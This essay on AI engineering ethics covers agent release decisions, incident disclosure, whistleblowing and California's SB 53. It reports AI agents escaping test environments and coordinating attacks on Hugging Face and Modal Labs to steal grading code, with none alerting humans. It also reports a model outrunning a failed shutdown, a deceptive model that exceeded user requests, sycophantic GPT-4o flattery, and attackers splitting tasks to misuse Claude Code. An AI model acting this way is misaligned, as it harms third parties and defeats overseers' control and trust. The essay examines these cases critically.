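Releasing an agent as open source lets outsiders find and fix faults that its engineer missed, but the engineer can't choose who runs it or switch off other people's copies. The engineer still chooses the default settings. If the agent asks by default before it publishes or buys anything, users have to remove that protection deliberately, and many people never change a default. In Shambaugh's case, the operator apparently wanted an agent that could act without review. An operator who turns off a safeguard takes on much of the responsibility for what follows, but the engineer keeps more of it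 if the safeguard was off by default.

### A spying campaign

Anthropic was in a much better position to respond when spies misused its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that the agent had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had pretended to be a security firm carrying out defensive tests and divided the job into tasks that each looked innocent on its own.

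Any company that sells a coding agent should expect hackers to want it, so this kind of misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The particular deception and the small amount of human work involved were harder to predict, but Anthropic's response didn't depend on having predicted them. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this because it ran the model on its own servers, where it could see what users were doing and cut them off.

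The response still came too late for the organisations the spies had already entered. Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. Nobody can infer from one detected campaign how many others went unnoticed.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't monitor or ban the people who download them, so it has to prevent misuse before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

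Moonshot therefore doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. An attacker can usually try again after a failure, so unless the model always fails at the same tasks, the higher failure rate will stop few determined people. Someone with enough skill could also restore some of what Moonshot removed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* advises anyone who shares weights to consider how a malicious user might modify the model, for instance by training it further.

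Moonshot still deserves credit for accepting a worse score, though honest users lost something too, because the same skills help people test their own defences. It also gave the model extra training to address foreseeable misuse. Recital 65 of the AI Act, in a copy published by DATUREX GmbH, states that even providers of high-risk systems should not be required to do such training, though they should consider it.

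Moonshot released the model on 23 October and, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), made the weights public on 4 November. Moonshot therefore had only twelve days to learn how people misused the model before it could no longer withdraw it.

### Months before anyone knew

Agents also do harmful things that no user has asked for, and builders can hardly predict these in detail either. Builders still have a duty to notice such harm quickly and tell the people affected. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to do this.

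In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026). If a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have become a suspect, so the incident's small effect is a poor measure of how serious the failure was.

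Part of the delay came from not checking the records sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. By then it had notified six Australian government sites. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 institutions. OpenAI had kept the records but was still searching them months after some of the events. A log can shorten a delay only if a person or a program checks it soon after the agent acts.

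In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had acted on real websites during testing or internal use. Limited access wouldn't have helped the Philadelphia police, because an agent with a live internet connection can affect strangers before it has any customers. Narrow permissions therefore have to begin with the tests. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

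A builder may reasonably want to understand an incident before describing it in public, but that is a poor reason for not telling the affected organisation, which may need to change its passwords or check its records the same day. European data-protection law generally gives companies 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator. A similar rule for agents would lead companies to report incidents sooner, but the time limit would never start for a company that didn't look for them.

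### Learning from release

OpenAI calls its approach to this uncertainty iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and correcting them based on what happens in use. It argues that real use reveals threats that theory would miss, that gradual releases give society time to adapt, and that people get the benefits sooner.

The argument depends on AI improving in fairly small steps. OpenAI says it once expected a sudden leap to human-level AI, so it treated its early model GPT-2 more cautiously than the model's power seemed to warrant. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that lessons from one help with the next. Those lessons may not carry over to a model that is much more capable than the one before, and OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

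Engineers can discover some failures without releasing an agent. Microsoft's red team found new kinds of failure by attacking working agents. But no red team is as large or as varied as the public, and testers could easily have missed something like the attack on Shambaugh.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes the company's account of GPT-2. He said the release was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared what it had learned at each step (Fortune, 2025). He also objected that OpenAI's newer position favours release unless danger is certain.

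This dispute matters beyond the history because people use the same phrase for two very different practices. One builder gives a system to a few people and studies what they do with it before admitting more. Another gives it to everyone and repairs the safeguards when they fail. Both learn from experience, but the second exposes the whole public to each mistake.

### Robinson's objection

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI's safety team, criticised iterative deployment in an essay for The Atlantic. Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing dangerous capabilities and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). In a passage that Bot Mutiny reproduces, Robinson writes that looking for problems and improving safeguards in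 response "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Robinson wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

Brundage and, almost certainly, Robinson helped write OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents, which gives advice on limiting, monitoring and stopping them. Both have since publicly criticised how the company releases its systems. Brundage was a lead author, and Shavit and colleagues list a David G. Robinson among the contributing authors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *David G. Robinson* describes someone who co-founded Upturn and worked at Cornell, Berkeley and Apple University. The Org's *David Robinson* gives the same career to a member of OpenAI's safety systems team who joined in May 2023, which fits the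 three and a half years that the essay's Robinson spent there.

The claim that trial and error guarantees periodic failures proves little by itself, because every method does. Engineers in aviation, a field Robinson admires, learned much of what they know about safety from crashes. The claim that the failures are growing is more serious. Suppose each new version of an agent fails half as often as the last but does three times as much damage when it fails. The expected damage then rises by half with every release, even though the builder is learning quickly. Iterative deployment makes people safer only if safeguards improve faster than the damage from each failure grows, and nobody has published figures that would show whether they do.

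Robinson's main example was a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, describes Robinson's complaint as being about a failure to stop AI from going rogue during testing. If that is right, the breach is weak evidence about releasing products in stages, and better evidence that OpenAI's habit of repairing safeguards after they fail extended to its own tests, where the public had no reason to expect danger.

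OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and two recent decisions give this some support. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI had shelved the launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests, and The News International adds that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models. A company that always released first and repaired later wouldn't have done either. But both decisions followed months of incidents, so they are also what we would expect from Robinson's description of the company.

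The two sides' stated positions overlap a good deal. OpenAI also cites aerospace and nuclear power as models for its layers of protection. In reply, Robinson reports never having met a colleague, in three and a half years at the company, with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running reactors without a meltdown. Hiring such people would be fairly cheap. Copying their methods would be harder, because engineers understand how a reactor fails far better than how an agent does. Layers of protection also help much less when they share a weakness, as the invoice team's two models did.

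The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI more intelligent than people, goes further than Robinson and treats uncertainty as a reason to wait. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance that such AI would kill everyone, companies should not build it until they know how to avoid that. It also rejects as absurd the claim that science can't study the problem in the meantime. The argument is very strong where the first failure could leave nobody alive to correct it, but it gives a builder no reason to hold back a scheduling agent whose worst mistake is a missed meeting.

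Most agents fall between these cases, and a builder can place one by asking what its worst failure at the next stage would do, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether anyone could undo it. Robinson asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock hospitals' computer systems. Patients could die before the builder learned anything from the failure. Instead of releasing such an agent widely, the builder would do better to use one of the options OpenAI suggests for models whose risks become unacceptable: testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only what they produce.

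## What can engineers do when safeguards fall short before release?

Managers usually decide whether to release an agent widely or keep it in secure testing. An engineer who thinks the decision is wrong can respond in at least seven ways, from writing a note to leaving the company. Engineering ethicists mostly regard the responses that require little personal sacrifice as duties and those that require a lot as rights. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies tried several of these responses, with very mixed results.

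### From a note to a resignation

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching an agent that tidies shared folders. In 1,000 test jobs, the agent permanently deleted the wrong file five times. The table lists what one of its engineers could do, roughly in order of how hard each option would be on the engineer.

| Option | What the engineer might do | Permitted or required? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the concern | Email the manager the five failures and the conditions of the test | Required by the ACM Code, which tells professionals to report signs of risk |
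| Propose a safeguard | Ask for deleted files to stay recoverable for 30 days | Not stated in any of the main codes, but a fair reading of the duty to minimise harm |
| Escalate | Take the problem to whoever can move the launch date | Required by the NSPE code if managers overrule the engineer and endanger life or property |
| Refuse the work | Decline to approve the release | Usually permitted, occasionally required |
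| Organise | Ask colleagues to sign a joint request | Permitted |
| Go outside | Tell a regulator, the customers or the press | Permitted under some conditions, required under stricter ones |
| Resign | Leave, quietly or with a public explanation | Permitted, rarely required |

The risk of each option varies from person to person. An engineer with an offer from a rival company may lose less by resigning than by going to the press, while someone whose visa depends on the job may find even an email to an executive risky.

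A specific proposal is often the most useful of the steps that take little effort. A manager can approve "Keep deleted files for 30 days, which will take three days to build" much more easily than "This agent isn't safe," which would mean accepting a delay of unknown length. An engineer can also appeal to the company's written commitments, though the company may withdraw them. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

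Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as a social experiment, defended a right of "conscientious refusal", which lets engineers decline work they believe is unethical. The NSPE code makes refusal a duty in one case, when an employer insists on plans that don't conform to applicable engineering standards. The engineer must then notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This rule applies readily to bridges, which have detailed standards, but it would seldom apply to an agent that tidies folders, because very few comparable standards exist.

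Professional bodies have become more tolerant of collective action. Older versions of the NSPE code forbade engineers to join strikes, picket lines or "other collective coercive action". The current code has no such ban.

### When to go public

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for going outside a company in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981). De George was writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Engineers may go public, in this account, if three things are true:

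- The product will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- They have told their superiors.
- Having got nowhere, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Engineers are obliged to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. De George concluded that the Pinto engineers were not obliged to do so.

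For AI agents, De George's condition about preventing harm depends a good deal on how the company releases its product. If the agent runs on the company's own servers, publicity might persuade managers to withdraw it within hours, even after launch. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the warning has to come before publication. An engineer who first tries every internal channel, as the third condition requires, could finish too late for a warning to be useful. The conditions therefore work best when internal channels are fast.

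Michael Davis thought De George's conditions for whistleblowing were too demanding. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he points out that whistleblowers rarely have strong evidence that they will succeed, and that many reveal harm that has already happened. He bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity instead. In his view, people must reveal what they know if their employer is doing serious moral wrong and their own work will contribute to it unless they speak.

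On this view, the engineer who wrote the folder agent's delete command has a stronger duty than a colleague in accounts who overheard the story, which seems right. But Davis also requires the engineer's belief in the wrongdoing to be justified and true, and many disputes before a release are honest disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. De George's conditions help more in those disputes, because an engineer can check most of the conditions without first proving that the managers did wrong.

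### Roger Boisjoly

Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985, six months before Challenger's last flight, Boisjoly wrote a memo to Robert Lund about the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Boisjoly warned that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. The company set up a team but gave it little support.

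The night before the launch, Boisjoly and other engineers argued against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Managers pressed them for proof. Boisjoly had photographs of damaged seals but couldn't quantify the danger. He later complained that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when someone should have had to prove it safe.

The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' original recommendation. Boisjoly had recorded the concern, proposed a remedy and escalated it, but the warning stopped a level or two below those officials. An engineer who escalates a concern should therefore find out who will make the decision and ask that person for an answer.

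After the accident, Boisjoly gave the commission the memos and testified. Doing so could not save the astronauts, so it doesn't meet De George's test for a required disclosure. Davis thinks it was required anyway, because staying silent would have made him part of a misleading account of what had gone wrong.

### A chat model that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem with a chat model instead of an agent. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

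*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes the evidence OpenAI had before it released the update. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, so it had no bad score to weigh against the good ones. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

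The testers, like Boisjoly, had a justified worry but couldn't quantify it. One remedy is to turn the worry into a test. A tester who suspected flattery could have spent an afternoon giving the old and new models 50 plainly bad business plans and counting how many each one praised. But a company should listen even without such a test, because experts often notice a problem before they can measure it.

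OpenAI seems to have accepted that point. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. This was a better reply than most companies give, since it admitted that the testers had been right and changed the rule that had led it to override them. The case was also unusually easy for outsiders to judge, because millions of people could see within days that the testers had been right.

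### Two warnings at OpenAI

A year later, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), whose reporters saw the messages. In the version that Business Standard (2026) reprinted, the employees also said that OpenAI introduced no further security measures in response.

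Months after the emails, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had hacked into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI software-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI first suggested that the agents did this to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the code of the program that would grade them.

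NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) summarises the investigations. Over several months, more than 1,000 agents escaped through at least one previously unknown software flaw. They found a way to communicate, divided up the work and passed information to later agents. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 others followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

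That last finding supports the two employees' concern. If agents don't report one another, a company will learn of such behaviour only when people or separate programs are watching. The finding doesn't prove that their advice would have prevented the attack. In a later incident, on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Better monitoring in the spring might have shortened the first incident without stopping it.

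According to The New York Times, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems. Its conduct in August fits that reply better than its conduct in the spring. After the attack, OpenAI announced new security measures and said it had stopped some training for two weeks, its first pause in development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", but the evidence would have been stronger if it had paused in response to the emails.

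Independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded them too. They said they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and could have exposed users' chat logs. This suggests that managers' distrust of complaints from their own staff wasn't the only problem.

Under De George's conditions, the two employees were probably permitted to go public before the attack if they had also taken their concerns to the board. It is much less clear that they were obliged to. They had documents, but an obligation would also have required them to show that a newspaper story about weak monitoring would change the release schedule.

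### When the engineer is wrong

Newspapers seldom report warnings that turn out to be mistaken, so published cases make insiders look more reliable than they are. Executives may hear dozens of concerns before each launch and can't stop for all of them. Engineers also see only part of a system. An engineer who worries about deleted files may not know that the customers all keep backups.

How sure an engineer needs to be depends on what the engineer is asking for. Let $p$ be the chance that the warning is right, $H$ the harm if it is, $r$ the share of that harm that the proposed measure would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

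$$p > \frac{C}{rH}$$

Suppose the folder agent would do $5 million of damage if the engineer's warning is right. A week of extra testing would cost $100,000 and prevent 80% of the damage, so the company should pay for it if the warning has more than a 2.5% chance of being right. Cancelling the product would prevent all of the damage but cost $3 million, so the company should cancel only if that chance is above 60%.

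These figures are invented, but they show why managers shouldn't dismiss a person whose last few warnings were wrong. A cheap check can be worthwhile even if most such warnings turn out to be wrong. A company and its engineers can also disagree even when both have considered the odds carefully. If executives count the company's losses in $H$ but not its customers', they will demand far more certainty before acting on a warning than the public would want.

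The two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring, which costs much less than abandoning a model. Executives could have doubted them and still agreed.

### What engineers feel able to do

Many engineers don't think they can choose from the whole list of options, though ethicists write as if they can. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked in software and interviewed 21, across five continents. They let participants say what troubled them instead of asking about a set of principles. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

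Most of the study covers what happened when participants tried to resolve their concerns. Their own insecure circumstances and their organisations' incentives hindered them, and even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to fix the problems they had noticed. Widder and his co-authors conclude that training people to spot ethical problems isn't enough, and that engineers need help to build collective power.

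The study can't show how often engineers fail, because its participants weren't a random sample and people with an unresolved grievance may be more willing to answer a survey about ethics. But it is good evidence about why they fail, and the reasons match what IBM's agent developers said in 2026, when they described competing business priorities and risks that seemed to belong to another team.

*Power and Play* (2024), a later experiment, gives some support to the idea of collective power. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game that prompts people to discuss the ethics of AI. They found that a hypothetical discussion was unlikely to change a product directly, because power within the group and ideas about what was "in scope" still affected what people would say. But the game could help people discover which colleagues shared their worries.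 This finding is tentative because only four teams took part. If it is right, a pre-mortem may be useful to a worried engineer even when managers ignore the list, because the engineer learns whom to ask for support.

### Signing together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on controlling the speed of automated AI development through technology and rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers.

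A blog post by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and an early count of signatures, using LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares understate support among the people who build models, because the totals also include employees such as lawyers and sales staff. Senior technical people signed at a much higher rate. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

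Both companies endorsed the statement, so signing it was fairly safe but hardly an act of dissent. OpenAI said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to contribute to tools for doing so. The signers asked nothing of their own employers, so signing would not have solved the problem for an engineer who thought that next week's release lacked a safeguard.

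The signers looked to the government because, they wrote, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and companies that agree to delay together can be sued. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit accusing both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of coordinating, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

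Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the joint statement's wording was far too gentle. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential. thezvi replied that the signers were deliberately vague, because people who disagree about the danger could still agree to prepare for it. The gentle wording probably attracted more signers, but it also makes it harder to tell what they believe. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao signed believing that survival depends on one.

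Engineers can also use joint letters to show others where they stand. When hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI, they wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees' strategy only makes sense if people at rival companies know about each other's refusals, which a private email to a manager can't achieve.

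The clearest recent success of staff pressure at OpenAI was over politics, not safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Employees objected to the company's links with the group, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed the head of global affairs to clarify them. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group. Based on internal messages, Lovely (2026) credits the employees in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

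It may have been a limited victory. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that one of the group's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". A company also gives up much less by making a public statement than by delaying a product, so engineers can't assume the same pressure would delay a release.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

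Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon told NPR that AI systems were improving very quickly, and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely or whether anyone would find out in time.

Safety researchers had already issued public warnings when leaving OpenAI and Anthropic, including several in one week in February, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Coxon's posts reached far more people, with more than 150 million views within days according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”*, 2026), and members of Congress from both parties responded. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside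 Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day.

The companies had reasons besides Coxon to make those promises. The Hugging Face investigations had recently appeared, and Anthropic disclosed another incident of its own the day after Coxon resigned. Coxon thought "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies easier to reach. The attention also didn't lead to binding rules that month. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

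The usual objection to resigning is that it removes a careful person from the place where care is most needed. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave a declining organisation. If three of a team's ten engineers want to delay a launch and all three resign, nobody left on the team will want the delay.

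This objection is strong for someone who runs safety tests or has to approve a release. It is weaker for Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage when a model gains most of its general abilities. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses an internal critic, but it also loses some of its ability to build stronger models.

People can also overestimate how much good they do by staying. Hirschman observed that officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the US government partly because each believed things would be worse without them. An engineer can test that belief by trying to name a decision that changed in the past year because of something they said. If there isn't one, staying may still be reasonable, but the reason is probably the salary or the hope of future influence.

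An engineer who objects to one missing safeguard will usually do better to ask for it in writing before resigning, and to say what will follow if the answer is no. Someone who resigns loses access to test results and can no longer propose safeguards in meetings. Hirschman thought that a credible threat to leave makes people listen, and someone who has already left can't make that threat. Coxon's warning, by contrast, was mainly about the race between companies, which a manager would find hard to address by fixing one product.

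### Did employees stop Astra?

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September. Three days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This model is separate from the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose release OpenAI had slowed in August because of its hacking ability. Both decisions in September came within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, which raises the question of whether employees forced them.

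OpenAI gave other reasons for pausing training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its incident report linked the pause to the escape of 20 September, in which an internal research model got around limits on its internet access. The company said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

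*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the Associated Press's account of the pause, mentions pressure from lawmakers and technology experts but not from staff. The best evidence of internal pressure concerns the weeks before the pause. The week Coxon resigned, Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this shift to former researchers' warnings, resignations and the disclosures about escaped agents.

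No published account describes an employee's objection stopping the model. Employees probably made it easier for OpenAI to accept a delay, while the incident and the test results determined its timing. Jain and Pachocki had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Pachocki had publicly called for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Insiders also had influence through their ordinary jobs, since someone who runs the safety tests and can get a release stopped doesn't need a petition to do it.

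That is a large change from the two employees' experience, when the release date took priority over concerns about testing. Between the two events, OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, and the Senate had begun an investigation. It isn't clear how long the change will last. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future. Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the pause seems to have set back OpenAI's product line fairly little.

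Some people suspect that such decisions are advertising, since warnings about a model's power can impress investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer while reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Fortune (2026) observed that they now seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

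The suspicion is more plausible for general statements than for a cancelled launch, which delays revenue and gives competitors an opening. It is least plausible for the employees' emails, which were private and asked for something that would have slowed the company down. But outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right and compared the decision to holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli noted, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI could have addressed much of the suspicion by publishing how often the model deceived its testers, and in what kinds of task.

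## What protects an engineer who speaks up?

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring might have had little legal protection if the company had fired them for it. American law mostly protects whistleblowers (workers who report danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act) when they report that their employer is breaking the law. A company can release a dangerous AI agent without breaking the law. Since January 2026, a California law has partly filled this gap, but only for some employees of the companies that train the most powerful models.

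### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, while protections for workers at private companies generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York also protects reports of danger. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, points out that AI workers have no rules written for their industry, unlike workers in nuclear and airline safety.

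An engineer can have more legal protection for reporting fraud than for reporting a danger. Suppose one engineer at a publicly traded company reports that it is deceiving investors about how much work its agent does. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect that engineer, and its remedies include reinstatement and back pay, according to Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. A second engineer reports that the same agent will probably erase a hospital's records. To be protected, that engineer has to find a law that the company is breaking.

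Trade-secret law has the same gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets workers reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which protects particular information, it forbade criticism even if the criticism revealed no secrets. Someone who signed could not publicly say that the company tested its models carelessly, even if the facts were widely known.

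Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign the agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about dangers they saw, and that whistleblower laws did little to protect people who reported risks that weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to allow open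 criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. The last request resembles Richard De George's conditions for permissible whistleblowing.

### What California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American state law to respond to these complaints in detail. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Other companies have probably passed that threshold since then with newer models. The law does not cover a small firm that rents a model and builds an agent on it.

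An older section of California's Labor Code protects every employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of SB 53 itself to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to correct the problem. SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who knows that a published safety claim is false can now tell the authorities. LawAI considers this one of SB 53's main achievements.

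The second protection is new in kind, because it covers dangers that break no law, but far fewer people have it. Only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", can use it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

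- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks the phrase could include everyone who works on information security or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and says a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

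Contractors have neither protection, although AI companies often hire them to attack models or evaluate their safety. So a contractor may be the first to find a serious weakness and the easiest to dismiss for mentioning it. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that they are really employees.

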